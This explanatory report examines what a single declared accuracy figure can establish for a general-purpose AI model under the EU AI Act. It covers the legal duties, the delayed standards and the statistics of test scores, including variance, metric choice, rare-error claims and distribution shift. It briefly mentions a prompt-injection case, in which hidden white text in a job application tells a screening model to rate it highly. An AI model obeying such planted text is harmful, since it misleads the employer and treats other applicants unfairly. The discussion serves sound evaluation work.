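# What a single declared performance figure can mean for a general-purpose AI model

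## What must a provider declare, and does the duty cover general-purpose models?

A declared performance figure is a number, such as "92% accurate", that a company gives buyers or users to describe how accurate or robust its AI system is. Companies already print such figures in brochures voluntarily, but the European Union will soon require them for some systems under the AI Act, a regulation it adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. The Act classifies AI systems by the harm they could do. Anyone who sells a "high-risk" system will have to state its accuracy in the instructions for use, the document that tells customers what the product is for and how well it performs.

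The duty is easiest to apply to a product that does one thing. A camera that reads number plates gets each plate either right or wrong, and next month's plates look much like last month's. Many newer products instead use a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The same model may draft letters in one product and sort insurance claims in another, so a buyer cannot tell from a figure for the model how well it will do the buyer's own task.

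Suppose a software firm licenses a general-purpose language model from its developer. The firm writes instructions for the model, adds an interface for recruiters, and sells the result to a hospital as a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Under the Act, the firm is the provider of the system because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The developer is also a provider, of the model, because the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market. The tool counts as high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, including software that analyses and filters job applications.

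Before selling the tool, the firm tests it on 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already decided. These applications are the test set. The metric is the rule that turns the results into a number, here the share of applications on which the tool and the recruiters agree. The firm counts 1,840 agreements and prints 92%. Suppose the 2,000 were drawn from applications for office jobs at three large German companies. That wider population is the test distribution. The hospital's applicants are nurses, porters and radiographers, many of whom trained abroad. They make up the deployment distribution, and any difference between the two populations is called distribution shift. The firm can truthfully print 92%, but the hospital wants to know whether it may expect 92% for its own applicants, and the wording of the Act bears directly on that question.

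### What the provider has to state

*Article 15*(1), in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no number for "appropriate", but *Recital 74*, a non-binding passage of the preamble that guides interpretation, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The Act doesn't prescribe a way of measuring either; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods together with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for weights and measures. The duty to declare is a single sentence, Article 15(3), which requires the instructions to give the "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics".

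That sentence covers only accuracy. Article 15(4) covers robustness and requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, such as a badly scanned CV. It also addresses systems that keep learning after sale, whose biased outputs may return to them as new inputs, as could happen if the screening tool learned from the hospital's hires. Article 15(5) treats deliberate manipulation as a matter of cybersecurity. In the Act's terms, hidden white text telling the model to rate an application highly is therefore more naturally a security problem than a robustness problem. Engineers often use "robustness" for both, so a buyer who sees a robustness figure has to find out whether it measures how the system handles bad scans or hostile applicants.

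*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity against which the system "has been tested and validated and which can be expected" (Article 13(3)(b)(ii)).

Those few words make two claims. The first is that the tool agreed with the recruiters on 92% of the test applications, which the firm can back with records. The second is a forecast about future applications, made to employers the firm may never have met. The test result supports the forecast only if the hospital's applications resemble the test set in the respects that affect the tool's performance. The legislators seem to have seen this gap, since the same provision requires the provider to add "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on the expected level. For the screening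 tool, these would plausibly include languages or occupations missing from the test, and a new version of the underlying model.

The declared level could be either a minimum that the provider fixed in advance or the score that the system happened to get. Testing a system "against" a level suggests a minimum. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, takes a similar view in a non-binding guide on accuracy, which treats the documented metrics as minimums that the provider guarantees. Where the provider cannot guarantee them, the system has to alert a human that it needs supervision. On this reading, a firm whose system scored 92% might declare 85% because it could promise that figure much more safely. Article 13 seems to allow either convention, so a hospital comparing two tools should ask which one each provider followed.

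These provisions do not require a single figure. Article 15(3) refers to "levels" and "metrics", though the plurals may only reflect that the sentence covers high-risk systems in general. Article 13 is stronger evidence, because it concerns one system and still pairs a singular "level" with "its metrics". Article 13(3)(b)(v) adds, "when appropriate", performance for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. So the hospital's instructions might give the rate at which the tool passes over suitable applicants, the rate at which it lets unsuitable ones through, and both rates again for applicants over fifty. Quoting a single percentage is a marketing habit, but the Act does not forbid it. A provider with a simple product could perhaps comply with one metric at one level, since AESIA leaves the provider to choose the "metric (or metrics)" in light of the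 system's purpose and risks.

*Annex IV* of the European Commission's text comes closest to requiring a single number. It lists what belongs in the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities, including the "overall expected level of accuracy" for the intended purpose and the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups. The provider must also include its test logs, its signed and dated test reports, the main characteristics of its test data, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. These provisions give the hospital no right to see that documentation. The hospital receives the accuracy levels, the names of the metrics and, where appropriate, some information about the test data, while the explanation of the metrics goes to the authorities. It therefore depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, which Recital 74 urges providers to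 keep easy to understand and free of misleading statements.

"Accuracy" also has a wider meaning here than in statistics, where it is the share of all cases that a system gets right. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which commissioned technical standards for the Act, defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. Under the Decision, "statistical accuracy" is only one of several possible metrics. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a recruitment tool that rejects everybody is right 950 times and has a statistical accuracy of 95%, but it cannot find suitable applicants. AESIA's guide gives the example of a system that separates false complaints from true ones, whose provider measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This metric reflects how well the system tells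 the two kinds apart. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a declared 0.9 does not mean that the system gets 90% of cases right.

### When the duty reaches a general-purpose model

These requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not a system. It has no single intended purpose like those listed in Annex III, and nobody can use it to screen applicants until someone adds instructions and an interface. A developer that only licenses out a language model therefore doesn't have to declare an accuracy figure under Articles 13 and 15. The duty covers the model only indirectly, because the firm must declare the accuracy of its screening tool, which depends heavily on a model the firm did not make and may not be able to inspect.

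In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS treats the obligations for models and for systems as distinct and notes that different companies may have them. One company can also have both. A model developer that sold its own screening tool would be the provider of both the model and the system, and would have to declare the tool's accuracy like any other provider.

A deployer can become a provider, perhaps without noticing. Under Article 25, in the European Commission's text, a company takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that pastes applications into an ordinary office chatbot and asks for a shortlist has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose in this way. It would then have to establish an accuracy level for a use that the chatbot's maker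 may never have tested. The maker would normally have to cooperate and supply information, but Article 25(2) of the 2024 Act removes that obligation if the maker has clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one.

The software firm is in a better position, since it buys the model for a declared purpose. Article 25(4) of the 2024 text requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The paragraph doesn't list specific items or require an accuracy figure, so the firm has to bargain for what it wants. Advance notice of changes to the model and access to a fixed version for repeating its own tests would probably each be worth more to the firm than another benchmark score. It is unclear how much a small firm can get from a large AI company.

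Developers must document their models whether or not anyone builds a high-risk product on them. Article 53 of the 2024 Act requires them to keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also prepare a separate document that gives companies wanting to build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII requires this second document to cover at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use rules, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and some facts about the training data. It does not require a level of accuracy. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documents unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale.

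So the software firm may receive evaluation results from the developer, and a careful developer will offer them, but the minimum contents do not guarantee them. Even extensive results would show only how the model performed on the developer's tests. The firm itself has to produce evidence of how its tool performs when the model runs with the firm's instructions on a hospital's applications.

### Application dates and the missing standard

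No provider is under the duty yet. The high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, but the Union postponed them. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products covered by the safety legislation listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, so the developer already has documentation duties, but the firm's duty to declare is still a year away.

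One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists it, a product that complies with it has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that authorities must then prove that the product breaks the rules. Such a standard would matter more than usual for accuracy, because the Act leaves both the level and the metric open. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice it points developers to carries no presumption of conformity.

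The Commission first asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. Their joint committee on AI had put accuracy and robustness into one draft, prEN 18229-2. In February, the trade unions' newsletter on the committee's work, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), reported that the draft was about to go to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote. The plan had changed by July, when Luxembourg's overview of the projects, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 of the series as "Transparency" and had no part on accuracy or robustness among the major projects. Accuracy and robustness then became separate projects, which both began on 4 August 2026. The German standards body DIN lists accuracy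 as Part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5 in a separate entry. DIN still shows Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a document about transparency.

Even once it is published, Part 4 is unlikely to specify how accurate the recruitment screening tool must be. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy that are not specific to any sector. ISO/IEC 23282, which was still under development in July 2026, is more relevant to the tool because it covers evaluation methods for language-processing systems. ETUC describes it as guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting these methods, with requirements for carrying them out.

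It is uncertain whether the accuracy standard can be ready by December 2027. Under a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional, a standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The only precedent so far is the standard on quality management, whose enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, about nine months after the enquiry closed. DIN shows no enquiry draft yet for accuracy or robustness, and the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

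Outsiders cannot easily judge the committee's progress because its unfinished work is confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue of openness with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The duty to declare still applies if its start date arrives before the standard is ready. Under Annex IV, a provider without a harmonised standard must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead, so the software firm would have to choose its own metrics, run its own tests and defend both to the authorities.

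## What does a score on one test set establish?

The software firm's 92% supports a narrow forecast. If the firm sampled more applications for office jobs at the same three German companies and ran the same tool on them, agreement with recruiters would probably be close to 92%. The forecast covers only that metric, that population of applications and the tested configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, settings and surrounding software. If the firm rewrites the instructions or the developer updates the model, the 92% no longer describes the product the firm sells.

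### How far luck can move the score

Another 2,000 applications from the same population would have given a slightly different percentage. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a score p on n independent cases, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the sample's score and the population's) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Because n is under the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many cases. For 90% on 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 of a percentage point, so the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 points. For the firm's 92% on 2,000 applications, the interval is plus or minus 1.2 points.

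This formula holds only if the cases are independent, and test cases often come in groups. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get all five wrong, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first. For groups of m cases whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3 and plus or minus 1.9 points becomes 3.2. The 1,000 questions then give about as much precision as 333 independent ones. Clustered standard errors make this correction from the data. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses them, citing Miller's 2024 recommendation for language-model tests.

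The firm's applications are grouped too, since everyone applying for a vacancy faces the same job description and probably the same recruiter. If the 2,000 applications came from 100 vacancies with 20 applicants each, and outcomes within a vacancy had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would widen from 1.2 points to 2.0. Grouping by employer is harder to account for. Recruiters at one company may share habits, and the firm has data from only three companies, which is very little evidence of how much agreement varies between employers. The firm cannot use these data to calculate an interval that covers the hospital, which would be a fourth employer in a different line of work.

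Small differences between products are also less informative than they look. If a rival's tool scored 91% on its own 2,000 applications from the same population, the margin of error on the one-point difference would be about 1.7 points, even if every case were independent. Testing both tools on the same applications and comparing their results case by case would usually narrow that margin, because a difficult application would then be difficult for both.

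*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that such intervals can refer to. As NIST's *New Report* summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has the narrower interval because the questions are fixed, which leaves the model's own inconsistency as the only source of uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The hospital needs generalized accuracy, with its wider interval, because it is interested in applications beyond the 2,000 old ones that recruiters have already decided. Even generalized accuracy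 extends only to applications similar to the tested ones.

NIST also recommends considering the generalized linear mixed model, a technique common in other fields. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range. On results from 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks, it gave scores similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

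All of this assumes that the test cases were new to the model. Test items that leak into training data inflate scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. The firm's old applications are probably not on the internet, but the firm could still inflate the score itself. If it tried 20 equally good versions of its instructions on the same 2,000 applications and advertised the best result, luck alone could raise the score by up to about a point on average. The firm can avoid this by choosing the instructions on one set of applications and measuring the score on another.

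### Running the same test again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the tool can give the same application a different recommendation on a second try. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but turning it down to zero does not reliably remove the variation. The amount of variation also differs a great deal between models. *When Elo Lies* (2026) tested several models on the same programming-contest problems in three separate runs and rated each run on the Elo scale used in chess. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third. In chess, a player rated 349 points above an opponent, the gap between the first and third runs, could expect to win about 88% of the game points. Kimi K2's ratings on the same problems stayed between 1919 and 1948.

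Percentage scores can vary just as much. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which a model has to use external software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, so a seller who ran the test once could have advertised either figure in good faith. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points. If each task independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, so the runs varied about as much as chance would allow. Some of the variation came from the marking, because a second language model judges the answers and writes new criteria each time.

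Prompts and equipment add variation that the usual interval leaves out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested an AI judge, a language model that marks chatbots' answers, on a fixed set of answers. Asking the judge only for a label lowered the total by about four points. Small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can also lead a model to produce a different word. According to *MARO*, Atil and colleagues found in 2025 that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this, and that the variation can change the ranking of models. The firm may therefore get different scores on its own test machines and on the servers its customers use.

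Averaging several runs reduces only the part of the error that comes from inconsistency between runs. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. If σ² is the variance between problems and μ is the average variance between runs on the same problem, the variance of a score from n problems with R runs of each is (σ² + μ/R)/n. More runs shrink μ/R towards zero but leave σ² unchanged, so repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + μ/σ². The median factor across the 16 models was 1.34, which narrows an interval by 14%, and the best case was 23%. A tester needs more problems to narrow it further.

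Repeated runs can even mislead a tester who treats every result as an independent case. Two prompts and five runs on 99 problems give 990 results per model, and Zhou found that treating these as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. These figures come from one benchmark at one temperature, and repetition would help much more on a test as erratic as LiveMCPBench. Zhou advises running everything two or three times, which is enough to find out how large each part of the variance is.

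An average can also stay steady while the individual decisions behind it change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, rerunning the judge unchanged moved the total by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, because the changes mostly cancelled out. A steady total may be enough for a developer ranking chatbots. But if the screening tool behaved the same way, the firm could repeat its test and get 92% each time while many applicants got an interview on one run and a rejection on the next.

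Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how consistently models fail the same questions. In an example from NIST, a set of models scored roughly 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question, while more of their failures on the logic questions varied from one attempt to the next. A hospital can learn to watch for the kinds of application that a tool always gets wrong, but this doesn't help it catch errors that appear on some attempts and not others.

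### What the percentage counts

A precise and repeatable score may still measure something the buyer doesn't care about. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "benign" could score about as well, like the recruitment tool that rejects everybody. If 0.2% of cases are malignant, that program would be right in the other 99.8%.

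The trick is visible in other metrics. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malignant. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of malignant cases that the system flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign cases the system gets right, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The table compares three invented detectors on 100,000 moles, of which 200 are malignant.

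| Detector | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | undefined | 0% | 50% |
| Flags rarely | 120 | 80 | 99.84% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Flags readily | 180 | 4,990 | 94.99% | 3.5% | 90% | 92.5% |

The detector that finds most of the cancers has the highest recall and balanced accuracy, although 96 or 97 of every 100 people it flags are healthy. Its accuracy is the lowest, below that of the detector that finds none.

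Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice between such metrics is normative, meaning that it expresses a judgement about which harms matter more. Accuracy treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. Weighting the errors and picking the detector with the lowest total harm also requires a judgement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. The detector that flags readily misses 60 fewer cancers than the one that flags rarely but raises 4,910 more false alarms, so on this method it is better if a missed melanoma is worse than about 82 needless referrals. They also note that whether such an exchange rate exists at all is ethically controversial. Reporting several metrics separately makes the judgement easier to see, but someone still has to make it when setting the minimum for each.

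The argument seems right, but it doesn't make all metrics equally defensible. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is at least as bad as a false alarm will prefer the detector that rarely flags to the one that never does.

The 99.8% in the example may not have been accuracy in the statistical sense. The paper cites a news headline about a "99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", and the figure probably comes from DERM, a tool made by the British company Skin Analytics. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* gives 99.8% as DERM's negative predictive value, the share of lesions cleared by the tool that are free of the disease. According to Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, the analysis covered 33,693 lesions, of which 835 were melanomas. In a group with that proportion of melanomas, a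 tool that cleared every lesion would have a negative predictive value of 97.5%. DERM's figure is better than that, with 2 melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions instead of 25, but it does not measure the share of melanomas the tool catches. Skin Analytics now publishes that share separately, as a sensitivity of 97% on 1,889 melanomas, alongside a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

The software firm's 92% also doesn't show which kinds of error the tool made. The tool disagreed with the recruiters on 160 of the 2,000 applications. Suppose the recruiters had invited 200 applicants. If all 160 disagreements were applicants the recruiters wanted but the tool rejected, its recall is 20%. If all 160 were applicants the tool recommended but the recruiters rejected, its recall is 100% and its precision is 56%. A wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant, while a wasted interview harms the employer,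 so the firm's choice of metric also affects whose losses its brochure reflects. The margin of error depends on the metric too. A recall of 80% would have a margin of plus or minus 5.5 points, because it would be based on only the 200 suitable applicants rather than all 2,000 cases.

### Error rates close to zero

When a seller advertises the rate of a rare, serious error, a test may find no errors at all. The usual formula for the margin of error fails here because it gives a margin of zero when the observed rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A test with no errors in n cases therefore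 puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A small sample with no severe errors is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries and judged none of them likely to cause severe harm or death, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). By the rule of three, this result is compatible with errors that serious in up to about 3% of summaries.

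Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model generates. To support that figure with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total without finding another.

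Both numbers hold only if the checkers catch every error. If they caught only half, a clean result would have to cover 600,000 summaries. The cases must also be independent, but Pieces had written about 14 summaries for each patient by August 2023, and a mistake in one could easily reappear in the next. Thorough checking is also slow. Medical Device Network's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or around 250 years of full-time work. Checking only for severe errors would be faster, but at five minutes per summary it would still take 25,000 hours.

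When Pieces Technologies announced its millionth summary, it credited its low error rate to "collaborative and adversarial AI, human-in-the-loop supervision" and automated prompt engineering, among other techniques, and said it guaranteed the rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). These techniques may well have reduced errors, but the announcement does not give the number of errors found or the number of summaries checked, and measuring a rate requires both. It quotes a hospital executive who pointed to how rarely clinicians edited the summaries, but a busy doctor may leave a summary unedited without having checked it.

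The announcement put the severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, a limit 100 times higher than the one in the later advertisements. Supporting the 0.1% figure takes only about 3,000 checks that find no severe hallucinations, which a company could plausibly do. The chief executive added that Pieces was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. Supporting that claim would take three million checks without an error, but the company had generated little more than one million summaries in total.

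The Texas attorney general investigated the rates that Pieces Technologies advertised for its software under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using the software. A press release of 18 September 2024 announced an agreement with the company and called the rates "likely inaccurate". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the agreement imposed no financial penalty and that the company denied wrongdoing in it.

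The terms mostly concern disclosure. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must disclose "the meaning or definition" of the metric and the method it used to calculate it (quoted in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement*, 2024). It may instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. Pieces must also give customers documentation of its products' known limitations and risks, including whatever a user reasonably needs to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy" (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, 2024). The agreement ends after five years. Unlike the EU's Article 13, it requires the company to explain to customers how it calculated the number, unless an auditor supports the claim.

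Pieces maintained that it had stated its rate accurately. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification, which had taken several years to build, and that the industry had no common classification. The point about definitions is fair, because a rate of "severe" errors depends on who decides what is severe. But neither the company's statement nor the attorney general's announcement gave the number of summaries anyone had checked, and the announcement included no alternative estimate of the error rate.

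## Does the score still hold when the inputs change?

A company can measure its product's accuracy correctly and still mislead customers whose inputs differ from its test cases. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case of this kind against Workado, which had advertised its tool as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing, but Workado's users submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

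When the FTC announced the case, one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is true depends on what the 53% measures. The announcement gives it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but the analysis mentions only AI-generated text. If every text in the test was AI-written, 53% is the tool's recall. A tool with that recall that never mislabeled human writing would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix of human and AI text, which is still far below 98%.

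Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC approved a final order by three votes to none. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 forbids the company to advertise how well any AI-content detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must keep the test data, along with records of the data's sources and distribution and of any steps taken to keep training and test data from overlapping. It must also record why it thinks the test data suit the product's "expected use cases".

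The hospital would most like to see that last item from the software firm, but the order gives Workado's customers no right to see it. The FTC's earlier analysis described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online. The final order contains no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one. The FTC also rejected two advocacy groups' requests for compulsory independent testing.

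### How the population can change

Statisticians describe a population of cases by the joint probability P(x, y) of an input x and its right answer y. For the screening tool, x is an application and y is the recruiters' decision. The joint probability equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Workado's problem was also a covariate shift, since whether an AI wrote a text doesn't depend on the text's genre.

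In a label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, while the cases behind each answer look the same as before. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants were suitable, and the tool's 160 disagreements with the recruiters were 40 suitable applicants it rejected and 120 unsuitable ones it recommended. The tool then finds 80% of suitable applicants and rejects 93.3% of unsuitable ones. If half of the hospital's applicants are suitable and both rates hold, accuracy falls from 92% to 86.7%, but precision rises from 57% to 92% because there are fewer unsuitable applicants to recommend by mistake. Whether the declared figure overstates or understates the tool's performance at the hospital therefore depends on which metric the firm declared.

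In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. In recruitment, a five-year career break might count against an applicant for an office job but not against a nurse returning to work.

The hospital cannot always tell from its numbers whether it faces a label shift or a concept shift. It might invite half its applicants because it attracts unusually good ones, which could be a label shift, or because it is short of staff and has lowered its standards, which is a concept shift. In the second case, an application the German companies would have rejected now deserves an interview. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes a related point about weather forecasting, where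 label shift makes no sense because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain. Rain can't become more common while the atmospheric conditions that precede rainy days and those that precede dry days both stay the same.

### When reweighting can correct the figure

Suppose the tool agrees with recruiters on 95% of routine applications and 60% of unusual ones. If 90% of applications are routine, overall agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. At an employer where half the applications are unusual, overall agreement for the same tool is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60%, or 77.5%.

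Reweighting applies this correction to the test results by giving each test case a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Here a routine application gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an unusual one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. In a test of 2,000, the tool would be right on 1,710 of the 1,800 routine applications and 120 of the 200 unusual ones. After weighting, these count as 950 and 600, which gives 1,550 out of 2,000, or 77.5%. The hospital only has to count how many of its own applications are unusual, and doesn't need to know the right decision on any of them. For a label shift, the weights are based instead on the share of suitable applicants in each population.

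The corrected figure is less certain than the original because half of it depends on only 200 test cases. Its margin of error is about 3.4 points, up from 1.2, even if the hospital knows its exact mix of applications. The groups also have to be narrow enough. If most of the unusual applications in the test came from accountants with foreign degrees, the 60% may not apply to radiographers with foreign licences.

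Inputs that never appeared in the test are a harder problem, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 30% of the hospital's applications are in a language the test left out, and the tool scores 91.5% on the others. Its accuracy on the missing 30% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 94%, and no reanalysis of the old test can narrow that range. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, finds that language models handle mild changes in their inputs fairly well, but their performance can drop abruptly when the inputs are in another language or contain highly specialised jargon.

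Reweighting also fails when the right answers change. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a language model to imitate shoppers and forecast demand. New weights can fix the forecast if the simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, but they don't correct the error if the model also exaggerates how much those shoppers want the product. For that, the company needs data from real customers. Likewise, the hospital would need its own recruiters to judge some applications. Conformal methods, which attach a stated error rate to a set of possible answers, also depend on how the new cases relate to the old ones.

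If "right" means that the person would do the job well, employers can check a recruitment tool's recommendations only for the applicants they hired, because they never see how the others would have performed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate a model when the population shifts and such outcomes are missing for a selected group, but it assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable. The software firm avoids the missing outcomes by using recruiters' decisions as the right answers, but then its figure doesn't measure whether those decisions were good.

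### New test sets and new hospitals

Before language models dominated the field, researchers used image classifiers to measure how fragile scores are. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the people checking the labels the original instructions. The model that scored highest on the old test, with 83%, scored 72% on the new one. Because the new test had 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of that drop.

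Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, not that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test. The newest models had the most opportunity for such tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking barely changed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in the way the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. Correcting it left 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. So a difference that a careful team had tried to remove lowered the models' scores by about eight points. The software firm has made no such effort to match its test to the hospital's applications.

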